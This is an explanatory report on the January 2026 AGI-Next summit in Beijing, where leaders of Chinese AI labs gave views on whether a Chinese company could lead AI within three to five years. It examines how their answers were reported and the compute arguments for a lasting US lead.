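# The January 2026 AGI-Next summit and the forecast that the US lead in AI would last

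## The summit, its speakers and the question they were asked

AGI-Next was a conference on advanced artificial intelligence held in Beijing on January 10, 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent, four of China's main AI developers, took part. A panel discussion ended with the question of how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. One panelist put the chance at 20% and another called it quite high. Much of the press nonetheless reported a shared judgment that China was unlikely to overtake the United States.

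*The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, ChinaTalk's abridged English translation of the proceedings, lists Tsinghua University and Zhipu as the hosts. Zhong, reporting for the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, named the host as Tsinghua's Beijing Key Laboratory of Foundation Models (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build products). The two accounts are compatible, because Tang Jie, who convened the event, is a professor at Tsinghua and the founder of Zhipu. Zhipu was therefore a host of the event as well as one of the companies whose prospects the panel discussed.

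The programme began with talks by Tang on making machines think like humans, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot on model design, and Lin Junyang of Alibaba on the company's models and their direction. ChinaTalk's introduction also lists Yao Shunyu of Tencent as a keynote speaker, but its record includes only the other three talks. Li Guangmi then moderated a panel of Tang, Lin, Yao and the academic Yang Qiang. Yang Zhilin was not on the panel. A second English version of the panel, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, is worded more loosely but keeps some exchanges that ChinaTalk cut.

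The panel had four topics, and only the last was the contest with the United States. The others were how AI companies were starting to specialise, the next "paradigm" (the speakers' word for a basic method of making models more capable), and the prospects for agents (models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor). Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, closed the day by discussing whether machines could ever bear responsibility or become conscious. He argued that governance should aim at researchers and users more than at the machines.

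### The speakers

Tang Jie has worked at Tsinghua for about twenty years and built AMiner, a search engine for academic research, before turning to large models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, spun out of the university in 2019, and Tang is now its chief scientist. ChinaTalk describes the company as focused on state customers.

Yang Zhilin is the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. His talk was mostly about the engineering behind Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that can make two to three hundred tool calls during a task.

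Lin Junyang was technical lead for Qwen, the model family of the e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba. Lin's team had been releasing models in many sizes for anyone to download since August 2023. Many of its business users came through Alibaba's cloud service. Lin has since resigned, and Reuters' *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (2026) dates the announcement to March 4, less than two months after the summit. By August Lin had started a company in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) lists Tencent and a state fund among its backers.

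Yao Shunyu had the newest job of the group. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, announced Yao's appointment as chief AI scientist on December 17, 2025, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), and also put the 28-year-old in charge of its departments for large language models and AI infrastructure. Yao had studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024. Yao's best-known research is on agents and includes ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Yao appeared at the summit by video link. It was Yao's first public appearance since joining Tencent, according to Yu's *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (2026). Hy4, the latest model in Tencent's Hunyuan family, came out in November 2026, when Yao was still chief AI scientist, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI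 Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

Yao is easily confused with another AI researcher who has the same name in English. Both entered Tsinghua in 2015, graduated in 2019 (Tech Buzz China, 2026) and went on to American AI companies. The other Yao trained as a theoretical physicist, worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. In ChinaTalk's translation, Li credits the panelist with experience of DeepMind as well as OpenAI. This may be a mix-up of the two researchers, or a loose reference to research the Tencent Yao did at Google as a student. In Geopolitechs' version, Li only asks how Chinese labs compare with OpenAI and DeepMind.

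Yang Qiang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was the only panelist who did not represent a company. Yang's field is federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling their private data.

DeepSeek, the start-up that had done most to make Chinese AI famous, sent nobody. According to the transcript, it could not come "for reasons everyone knows", which ChinaTalk's translators take to mean that its staff were busy finishing a new model. ByteDance does not appear among the speakers either, although its Doubao app was then one of the most used AI products in the world. The panelists were well placed, but three of them had their employers' interests to consider, and the panel was a poor sample of the Chinese industry as a whole.

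### The moment

A year earlier, in January 2025, DeepSeek had released R1, a low-cost model that the news agency AFP described as on par with American rivals. Other Chinese companies followed with strong models of their own. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Chinese companies held nearly all of the top five places among freely downloadable models on the ranking site Artificial Analysis, where the American company Meta's Llama models had once dominated.

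Two Chinese AI start-ups listed in Hong Kong in the two days before the summit. Zhipu listed on January 8 and raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026) described it as the first of China's "AI tigers", a nickname for the country's leading AI start-ups, to go public. MiniMax, which makes a video generator and other consumer products, listed on January 9. It raised US$619 million and its shares more than doubled that day, while Zhipu's rose another 20.6%, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet announced a listing.

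The enthusiasm came despite Zhipu's loss of 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Not every founder wanted to go public. Yang Zhilin had argued in a December 31 letter to Moonshot's staff that private markets were still a more efficient source of money for an AI start-up.

### Models, compute and export controls

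Much of the panelists' disagreement was ultimately about compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to develop and run AI models. A language model turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program keeps adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions.

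Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results. Tang gave the example of GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released in July 2025. Users complained that it could not produce a working game in the style of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Tang's team collected many programming environments, in which a computer can check whether code does what it should, and trained the model on the outcomes.

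Running a finished model to answer users, called inference, also takes compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and inference about two. Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A 1,000-token answer would take only about 2 × 10¹⁴, but if 200 million people each asked for five such answers a day, the service would use as much compute in thirty days as pretraining did. An audience of that size is plausible, since Qwen's app had 203 million monthly users in February 2026, according to a count cited by Reuters.

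Experiments need chips too. Lin recalled that Qwen's smallest early model, with 1.8 billion parameters, began as an internal test bed because the team could not try every idea on a model with 7 billion. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide it between customers, the next model and research that may produce nothing useful. Computing is a large expense even for a small company. Caixin reported that Zhipu spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, of which 1.15 billion, or 72%, went on computing services. People in the industry often compare stocks of chips in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred.

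The speakers also took for granted the distinction between open-weight and closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines. The speakers mostly called these models "open source". A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and outsiders use it through an online service, if the company releases it at all. In January 2026, most leading Chinese models were open-weight, and most American frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time) were closed. AFP noted that open models attract users quickly but bring in less money. Comparing the two countries is also harder because a company may keep its best closed model to itself for months. Once the model is released, rivals can learn something from it by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

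American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, to China. They also restrict the equipment Chinese firms would need to make comparable chips themselves, above all machines for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. In January 2026, the terms on which Chinese companies could buy the H200, a somewhat older Nvidia chip, were still unsettled.

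Developers who turn to domestic chips need two to four times more computing power to train their models, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP. Their engineers also spend time adapting models to the domestic hardware. By the summer of 2026, scarce compute had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though export controls remained a main grievance, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

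### What Li Guangmi asked

The panel spoke Chinese, and the English versions of the question differ slightly. In ChinaTalk's version, Li asked for the probability that in three to five years "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team", and for the conditions China would have to meet to go "from being followers today to leaders in the future". In Geopolitechs's version, Li asked how likely it is that "the world's leading AI company could be Chinese". ChinaTalk also has Li repeating the question after Lin had spoken for some time without giving a figure, this time with "leading" instead of "most advanced". The wording matters because "most advanced" suggests technology, while "leading" could just as well mean revenue or users.

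The best company need not have the best model. Yao had made this point earlier on the panel, in another context. Most consumers use a chatbot as a better search engine and barely notice the difference between this year's model and last year's, whereas business customers will pay a premium for the strongest one available. A Chinese company with a hugely popular app could therefore lead the consumer market with a model some months behind the best. Another could publish the best model, give the parameters away and remain a modest business. Tests of model performance can be used to estimate the lag (the number of months a Chinese model takes to match an American one), but they address only part of what Li asked.

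The talk of followers and leaders makes it fairly clear that Li used "a Chinese team" to mean a company based in China, and the panelists seem to have taken it that way. Read literally, the phrase might also cover Chinese researchers at an American company, as both Yao Shunyus had recently been.

The question is about who leads three to five years after the summit, between January 2029 and January 2031. A Chinese company that took the lead in 2027 and lost it a year later would not count, nor would one that finished a close second. Only one company can be first, which lowers the probability that even an optimist about Chinese AI would give. A low probability is therefore compatible with a small gap between Chinese and American companies, or with no gap. If ten companies had an equal chance of leading in 2030 and three of them were Chinese, for example, the probability of a Chinese leader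 would be 30%.

Li also asked for a probability and a list of conditions together. A panelist could give the odds as of January 2026 or the odds if China solved its problems with chips, customers and risk-taking. Li did not ask anyone which they had given.

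## What each speaker said and how it was reported

Li asked the four panelists in turn how likely a Chinese company was to lead. Yao Shunyu called the probability quite high. Lin Junyang then said 20% when Li pressed for a figure, and was the only person at the summit to give a number. Tang Jie and Yang Qiang spoke hopefully about China's future but never said how likely a Chinese lead was. The remark behind the gloomiest headlines, that the gap with the United States might be widening, came from Tang's talk, not the panel. The quotations in the table come from ChinaTalk's translation.

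| Speaker | Talk or panel | View of China's prospects | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Panel | The probability is "quite high" | No number |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | Panel | A Chinese leader is possible but not likely | 20%, "already very optimistic" |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Panel | Consumer applications will flourish and business ones will quickly catch up | No number |
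| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Talk | The gap "might still be widening" | No number |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Panel | There is a gap in research, but conditions in China are improving | No number |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Talk | No forecast in the translated record | No number |

Lin thought China unlikely to overtake the United States, Yao thought it likely, Tang gave no odds, and Yang Zhilin was not there to answer. It is therefore wrong to say that the leaders of all four companies thought it unlikely. ChinaTalk only summarises Yang Zhilin's talk, so a passing remark on the subject may be missing. The only comparison with an American company in that summary is that Kimi K2 beat OpenAI on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

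### The answers and their translations

Yao answered first and argued that Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to work. The English versions differ in how confident Yao sounds. ChinaTalk uses "quite high", and so does Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), which includes a rough English version of a transcript by the Chinese technology outlet Quantum Bit. Geopolitechs uses "highly likely", which usually means well over 50%, whereas someone could call a 40% chance "quite high" if most people thought the event improbable. The milder wording is probably closer to the original, because two translations of separately published transcripts agree on it and Geopolitechs is the loosest translation of the three.

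Yao then said China still needed better lithography, stronger demand from business customers and more people willing to take risks. Li had asked for such a list as well as a probability, so these may not have been conditions on Yao's forecast. Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked which company would be most likely to lead if a new paradigm appeared in 2027, and Yao had named OpenAI. That answer is consistent with the forecast if a Chinese company can take the lead by improving on a method that an American company invented. Yao's examples of Chinese success, manufacturing and electric vehicles, also involved improving on methods invented elsewhere.

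Lin was more reluctant, calling it a dangerous question because a speaker at such an event was not supposed to pour cold water on things. Lin talked about compute and attitudes to risk before giving a number. The transcripts and press reports differ slightly on the number. ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs have 20%, and Wallstreetcn has "about 20%". *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Liu's analysis for CNN, quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" and then adding that 20% was already very optimistic. Bloomberg also reported "less than" 20%, according to 3DTested's *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance*.

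The plain 20% has better support. Transcript editors tidy up speech and could have dropped a "below", but this would have had to happen in both the transcript that ChinaTalk used and Quantum Bit's. A recording could settle the matter. Wall Street TV, an online outlet in New York, posted one, and Video Highlight's *清华 AGI-Next 圆桌对话* summarises it. The difference is small, because someone who calls 20% very optimistic would probably choose a lower figure as a best guess. "Below 20%" is therefore a fair account of Lin's opinion even if Lin never used the words.

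A second disagreement over Lin's words matters more. Comparing Chinese companies with OpenAI, Lin described the Chinese side as "relatively constrained" in the ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn versions, and as "relatively stretched thin" in Liu's. The Reuters report, which TechCentral republished, has "relatively strapped for cash", which turns a shortage of computing power into a shortage of money. Lin had just estimated that American compute exceeded China's by one to two orders of magnitude, and went on to explain that serving customers used up most of what the Chinese side had. Lin did then talk about rich and poor, but by the rich Lin meant those able to waste GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The distinction is important because a company with plenty of money can still be short of chips if export controls stop it from buying them.

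Tang's best-known remark was about the current gap between Chinese and American AI. Chinese companies had released many open-weight models, Tang said, and some people felt that China had overtaken America, but the gap might still be widening because most American models were closed and left out of the comparison. The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* similarly reports that the gap "may actually be widening". Geopolitechs quotes Tang as saying only that it "may not have narrowed", a weaker claim that would also be true if the gap had stayed the same. Tang seems to have said both, since in ChinaTalk's text Tang says that the gap may be widening and, a sentence later, that it had not narrowed in the way people imagined.

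Tang was more hopeful on the panel. Tang acknowledged that American companies' labs were ahead in research, but praised younger Chinese researchers for taking risks and said that the business environment was improving. Tang ended by saying that, if Chinese teams persisted, "maybe the ones who make it to the end will be us". This was not a forecast, and neither was the remark about the gap, which could widen for a year and then close in the next three.

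Yang Qiang's answer is the hardest to classify. Yang recalled that the internet began in the United States and that China caught up quickly, producing world-leading applications such as WeChat. Yang expected something similar in AI, first in consumer products and then in business products, and recommended that Chinese companies learn from Palantir, an American firm that adapts data and AI tools to each client's work. All of this concerns the use of AI, and a country could have the world's best applications without having the most advanced AI company. Yang can therefore be counted as an optimist about Chinese AI, but not clearly about the outcome Li asked about.

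### How a split panel became a consensus

Reuters and Bloomberg gave the same event almost opposite headlines. The Reuters headline, given in full in Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Is Closing in on US Technology Lead Despite Constraints* (2026), attributed the claim in that title to "AI researchers". Liu and Huang reported in Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* that some of the most prominent people in the field thought China "unlikely to eclipse the US in the global AI race anytime soon".

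Each news agency based its report on real remarks. Reuters gave Yao's forecast near the top and quoted Lin on the shortage of compute and Tang on young entrepreneurs' willingness to take risks. It left out Lin's 20% figure and Tang's warning that the gap might be widening. Its headline was stronger than its story, which began by reporting that China "can narrow" the gap. None of the speakers it quoted said that the gap was already closing. Bloomberg's headline matches Tang's warning, and its opening line matches Lin's forecast. Readers who saw only the two agencies' headlines could not have known that they came from different parts of the same discussion.

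Other outlets then attributed the pessimistic view more broadly. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) listed Tencent, Alibaba and Zhipu among the companies whose representatives had warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up. Tencent's Yao had described obstacles, including the shortage of advanced chipmaking machines, but had concluded that the chances were good. OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US* attributed the view that China was unlikely to catch up soon to "the country's leading AI researchers", although only Lin had given the figure in its headline.

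The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* was more careful. It noted that Yao was more optimistic than the others, but only in the third paragraph, and its headline attributed the admission to the whole industry. It also reported that Yao had cited three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up. That period came from Li's question, and Yao was answering a question about leading, not catching up. Several outlets replaced leading with catching up in this way. Catching up is easier than leading, so Lin would presumably have put its probability above 20%.

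Wallstreetcn shows most clearly how the reported consensus arose, because it printed a summary and a transcript on the same page. The summary says "several core figures" put the probability of China leading the next paradigm at no more than 20%, and one of its key points calls this an industry consensus. In the transcript, only Lin gives that number, and Yao calls the probability quite high. The summary reconciles the two by applying Yao's optimism to existing methods, which it says China is good at copying and improving, and Lin's 20% to new ones.

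Quantum Bit's editing may explain the mistake. In ChinaTalk's version, Lin says that Chinese innovation is possible but not very probable. Li then asks for a number and repeats the question about the world's leading company, and Lin answers 20%. Quantum Bit's text omits Li's interruption, so the 20% comes straight after the sentences about innovation and looks like the probability that China will innovate.

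Lin's answer was also the easiest to report because it was a number, was lower than people expected, and came from the technical head of China's most widely downloaded family of models. Li did not press Yao for a percentage. If Yao had said 50%, newspapers might well have reported a disagreement between Alibaba and Tencent.

Some coverage in Hong Kong and mainland China treated the contest with the United States as secondary. The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* led with the move from chatbots to agents, which had taken up more of the panel's time than the contest had. Caixin did the same, although it too reported that "speakers", in the plural, had warned that the gap with the United States could widen.

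### The lobbying theory and the speakers' motives

Semafor also reported that an unnamed China technology analyst suggested the speakers were expressing pessimism to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Donald Trump had already approved the exports, but the Chinese government had not yet cleared the imports and wanted companies to rely less on foreign technology.

The companies wanted H200 chips. Liu, citing Reuters, writes that Beijing later gave Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and ByteDance conditional approval to buy a certain number of them. A public complaint in early January that Chinese companies lacked compute would have suited Alibaba and Tencent well.

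Little else supports the theory. None of the panelists mentioned the H200 when answering Li's question, and Semafor itself said Beijing was reportedly about to approve the imports. Yao's complaint about lithography supports spending more on Chinese chipmaking at least as much as it supports buying from Nvidia. Tang did appeal to the government, but for a better environment that would give talented people more time to innovate. Li, the moderator, made the most direct request for compute, closing the panel with a call for more capital and chips for young researchers.

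The theory also fails to explain why the panel split. Tencent had as much reason as Alibaba to want H200s, yet its panelist, Yao, was the most optimistic. Yao could have been lobbying too, by promising success if someone solved the compute problem. But if both low and high forecasts count as lobbying, the forecasts cannot be evidence for the theory. A company may also want more chips because it really is short of them.

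Each speaker had other reasons to sound optimistic or pessimistic. The setting favoured optimism, as Lin's comment about cold water suggests, and Alibaba had little to gain from hearing its technical lead call a Chinese victory improbable. That makes Lin's pessimism somewhat more credible than a cheerful answer would have been. But Lin ran a team that had to share its compute with paying customers, and describing the shortage in public was a way of asking both Alibaba and the state for a larger share. A low forecast also lowers expectations. Geopolitechs includes a later exchange in which Lin said that not being the best in the world was acceptable as long as Qwen's models were useful to society. Lin resigned in March, but nothing Lin said at the summit shows that Lin was already planning to leave.

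Tang was in a more awkward position, because Zhipu had been a listed company for two days and its new shareholders would presumably have preferred to hear that Chinese models were winning. The warning therefore seems to go against Tang's financial interest, though only mildly, because it concerned Chinese models in general and Zhipu could still do well among them. After saying that success with open-weight models was partly an illusion, Tang moved straight on to the research that should come next, including work on memory and continual learning (a model's ability to go on learning after its training ends), which Zhipu was planning to do. Tang therefore also had a reason to say that current methods were not closing the gap, since this could help win support for new ones.

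Yao had the clearest incentive to be optimistic. Less than a month into the job, Yao had to build up Tencent's AI research and recruit people who could work elsewhere, and few of them would join a company whose chief scientist thought the Americans were bound to win. Yao had also just left OpenAI for Tencent. Taking that career risk could be a sign of real confidence in Chinese AI, or it could have given Yao a reason to become confident afterwards. Unlike the other panelists, Yao knew from the inside how a leading American AI company worked.

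Yang Qiang spoke as an academic but had also co-founded 4Paradigm, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, so Yang too may have had a commercial reason to be hopeful. Because Yang never said who would lead, the answer adds little evidence for either side.

Yao was still upbeat five months later, at a Tencent Cloud event in June. Yao dismissed concerns that Tencent was lagging and called the AI race a "long-term game", according to *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026). Yao also did not expect ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to remain the only "super apps", because new opportunities were bound to appear. However, Yao still had the same incentives, and a defence of Tencent at a Tencent event is weak evidence of what Yao then thought about China's chances of having the world's leading AI company.

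## The case that the US lead will last

Tang Jie argued that China was further behind than it looked, and Lin Junyang gave a reason to expect that it would stay behind. The two arguments support each other, but both speakers left out several steps. Tang made his point in a few sentences of a longer talk, and Lin was answering a question on the spot.

### Tang: the best American models are missing from the comparison

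Tang was answering people who thought the success of China's open-weight models meant that China had passed the United States. Chinese companies publish most of their best models and American companies do not, so a ranking of open-weight models compares China's best models with weaker American ones. A Chinese model can rank first even when the United States has a large lead overall.

That is hard to dispute, but it applies only to rankings of open-weight models. Anyone can pay to use the main closed American models and test them against Chinese ones, and Liu noted early in 2026 that closed American models still dominated the overall benchmarks. A ranking of every available model would understate the American lead only if American companies had better unreleased models and held them back for longer than Chinese companies do.

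Chinese companies have unreleased work too. In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin says that Qwen's models could take in more than a million tokens at once and that the team had reached several million internally. The hidden part of the lead is therefore the difference between how long American and Chinese companies have their models before releasing them. Suppose the best Chinese model on the market matches an American one released six months earlier. If the American company had its model for four months before release and the Chinese company had its own for one, the real lead is nine months.

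This makes the lead larger, but if the delays stay the same from year to year, the hidden part stays at three months, and tests of released models will still show correctly whether the lead is growing or shrinking. A gap that "might still be widening," as Tang put it, would need another cause, such as longer delays before American releases or faster research in American laboratories. On the panel, Tang conceded a gap in research, especially between the two countries' company laboratories, but did not explain where it came from.

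### Lin: the side with more compute can afford more failures

Lin did offer an explanation. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. The United States has ten to a hundred times as much compute as China.
2. American companies put a large part of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while Chinese companies use most of theirs to serve customers.
3. Nobody knows in advance which research ideas will work, so the side that can afford more failed experiments will probably find the next important method first.
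4. The company that finds it will stay ahead for long enough to count as the world's leader.

Lin stated the claims about the amount of compute and its use, and hinted at the claim about failed experiments by asking whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. Lin never said that the company that makes the next discovery would stay ahead. The forecast depends on that assumption, because Li Guangmi had asked which company would lead, not which would make the next discovery.

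The United States has more compute than China and uses a larger share of it for research, and these two advantages multiply. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute and uses half of it for research, while China uses a fifth of its own. American researchers would then have 25 times as much compute as Chinese researchers. Even if Chinese companies stopped serving customers and put all their compute into research, the ratio would still be five to one.

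Lin was comparing countries, but only one company can lead. China could in principle give a single company enough chips to match an American rival, although several strong developers currently share the supply. The gap in chip supply may also be smaller between companies than between the two countries. Researchers at Alibaba and Zhipu said they often get a fifth as many high-end chips as their peers at OpenAI and Google, according to a profile of Tang and Yang Zhilin that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in August 2026.

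If two companies use their compute to test ideas that all have the same small chance of working, and one runs ten times as many tests as the other, it will find a working method first about 91% of the time. With a hundred times as many tests, it will be first 99% of the time. The smaller company would have a 20% chance of being first only if the ratio were as low as four to one. Lin didn't do this calculation, and real research is messier. But if compute decided everything, Lin's estimate of the gap would justify a forecast well below 20%, so Lin presumably gave some weight to China's other advantages.

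Others in the industry share Lin's view of what matters. To Vima reported that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that chips, not people, were the most critical gap between Chinese and American companies. Laila Khawaja, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Technologies, told the newspaper that American companies spend much more on exploratory research, which could lead to sudden large advances.

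Lin also thought that wealthy Americans were more willing to lose money than wealthy people in China. Lin said the Americans had kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents, whereas wealthy Chinese would have preferred something safe. Besides chips, experimental research needs funders who accept that most of their money will produce nothing.

### How the arguments fit together

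Of the two arguments, only Lin's gives a reason for American research to move faster, but Tang's explains why the results might not show up in public comparisons. Secrecy also makes the lead harder to close, because a rival that distills a closed model gets only its answers, not its parameters or training methods, and cannot get even the answers before the model is released.

The combination can explain away almost any test result, which is a weakness. If Chinese models do well, a pessimist can reply that the Americans have something better in reserve. But companies eventually release most of what they build because they need the revenue. A lead that kept growing in private would therefore show up in public some months later as a longer lag between American models and the Chinese models that match them. If the lag stayed the same or shrank for a year or two, it would be fair to conclude that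 the gap was not widening.

A large gap in compute also does not imply a growing one. Li said on the panel that the compute of every leading model company grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's compute would reach the rival's present level in a year, and one with a hundredth would take two. If growth were only fourfold a year, the delays would be about 20 and 40 months. The American company's compute would also have grown by then, but the delay would stay the same as long as both grew equally fast. Compute would widen the gap only if China's grew more slowly than America's.

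### Where the reasoning could fail

American companies may waste much of their advantage, as Lin suggested. Some waste is unavoidable in a search for new methods, since nobody knows beforehand which experiments will be useless. Researchers also usually test their most promising ideas first, so a company that runs ten times as many experiments tests many worse ideas, and is less than ten times as likely to make a discovery. But to cancel a tenfold advantage, American companies would have to get only a tenth as much out of each chip, which seems unlikely.

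Copying is a more serious problem for the argument. A company that needs six months to reproduce each new method will always be behind if its rivals find one every six months. If important methods come along only every two years, it will have the same method as the leader for eighteen months of every twenty-four, and better engineering or a better product could put it ahead. Lin's conclusion is much stronger if discoveries come quickly or if companies can keep them secret. Chinese companies learn from each other quickly. To Vima describes how Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and computing power, and how DeepSeek used a training technique that Moonshot had refined. But these companies publish much of their research, and a secretive American laboratory is harder to copy. Distillation helps, and Anthropic has accused Zhipu and Moonshot of doing it on a large scale, but it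 transfers a model's abilities better than it reveals the method behind them.

Tang gave another reason to doubt the value of a large stock of chips. Tang said developers could increase their training data from 10 terabytes to 30, and perhaps to 100, but might spend one or two billion dollars on a small improvement. Tang proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in a model's ability per unit of investment. If making models bigger brings smaller and smaller gains, American companies will get less from their extra compute unless they use it to find something new.

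Tang expected universities to contribute to that search. Tang said that a few years earlier, companies had ten thousand GPUs where a university had one or none, but that the difference might now be only tenfold and academics could again produce important ideas. This is in tension with the pessimistic case, because if researchers with a tenth of the compute can innovate, a tenfold national gap should not stop Chinese companies from innovating. Tang added that professors in Silicon Valley were also returning to this kind of research, so the change would help both countries.

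### Scarcity, chips and younger researchers

Lin thought that a shortage of compute could lead to innovation. A company without enough chips has to design its algorithms and computing systems together to waste as little as possible, while a rich company has little reason to do so. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention is a good example of such an innovation. It stores a compressed version of the earlier part of a conversation, which greatly reduces the memory a model needs. But DeepSeek published the method, and an American company is free to use it on ten times as many chips. Efficiency will close the gap only if Chinese companies keep their methods secret or their rivals do not adopt them.

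Designing the next model and the next chip together could bring a more lasting advantage, because a rival cannot copy a chip by reading a paper. Lin described a missed chance to do this. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team, which needed three years to produce a new chip, asked whether models would still be multimodal (able to handle images or sound as well as text) by then, and whether they would still be Transformers, the design behind almost all large language models. Lin replied that it was not even certain Lin would still be at Alibaba in three years. Neither side really understood the other's work, and nothing came of the discussion. Models did remain multimodal Transformers, and Lin regretted not having pushed harder.

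The story also shows why the idea is risky. Building a chip around the calculations that one kind of model needs can make it more efficient, but the chip may be a poor fit for whatever replaces that model. It would be most valuable if the basic design of models changed little, whereas Tang was hoping for a new paradigm. The timing is also tight. A three-year project that began at the time of the summit would finish in January 2029, just as the period in Li's question begins, and a Chinese factory would still have to be able to mass-produce the chip.

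Tang put more hope in younger researchers such as Lin and Yao Shunyu, and joked that professors of Tang's own generation were the unluckiest, because their elders had not retired and the world had already passed to their juniors. Tang accepted Lin's complaint about delivery work but thought that policy could help, and appealed to the government for a better environment. By the earlier figures, though, Chinese researchers would still have a fifth of the American research compute even if they did no work for customers.

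### What Tang and Lin have said and done since

Tang sounded much more confident by June 2026. Elon Musk, the founder of the American AI company xAI, predicted on X that a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship model, would probably appear in the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long". The exchange, which Shen described in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*, followed the release of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. That model had just come second to Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see).

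This change of tone doesn't necessarily mean Tang had changed his mind about the lead. He was talking about matching an existing model. If a Chinese company did so in December, it would be at least half a year behind Anthropic, which might have something better by then. Tang also had a new product to promote.

In July, Tang sent Zhipu's staff a memo that announced a "Touch High Plan" to put research ahead of short-term sales and included the line "Anything short of the summit is failure", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. To Vima quotes a July memo in which Tang wrote that whoever first pushed the technological limit "even an inch higher" would redefine what was possible in every industry. Tang evidently agrees with Lin that being first matters a great deal and wants Zhipu to spend more of its effort on getting there, but the plan does not provide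 the chips.

Tang also argued that month that frontier AI should stay open to everyone, because safety comes from wide participation and oversight. Popa's *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026) points out that Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models. Such limits would weaken Tang's January argument, which assumed that the world could see what Chinese companies had built, and foreign comparisons might miss the best Chinese models. Tang remains chief scientist of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which was training its next flagship model in August.

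Lin does not seem to have publicly revised the 20% forecast. Lin resigned suddenly from Alibaba in March, and Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) mentions reports that several other members of the Qwen team left at about the same time. The venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China) led the first announced investment round of Lin's new company, Pragmatik Labs, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*.

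The company's name refers to both pragmatism and pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that drew Lin to the subject, according to 凤凰网's *前千问负责人林俊旸杀回来了* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch. Pragmatik plans to build agents for office and industrial work and agents that control robots, both of which Lin had discussed at the summit. Lin no longer has to share compute with Alibaba's cloud customers, but has also given up access to Alibaba's chips. At the summit, Lin had complained that serving customers used up compute, but also said that users' requests improved Qwen's models. Pragmatik intends to put its research into use early and use feedback to help decide what to study next.

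## The case that a Chinese company could lead within five years

Yao Shunyu saw many of the same obstacles as Lin Junyang but was more hopeful. His main reason was China's record in manufacturing and electric vehicles, where it had repeatedly reproduced other people's discoveries and then improved on them.

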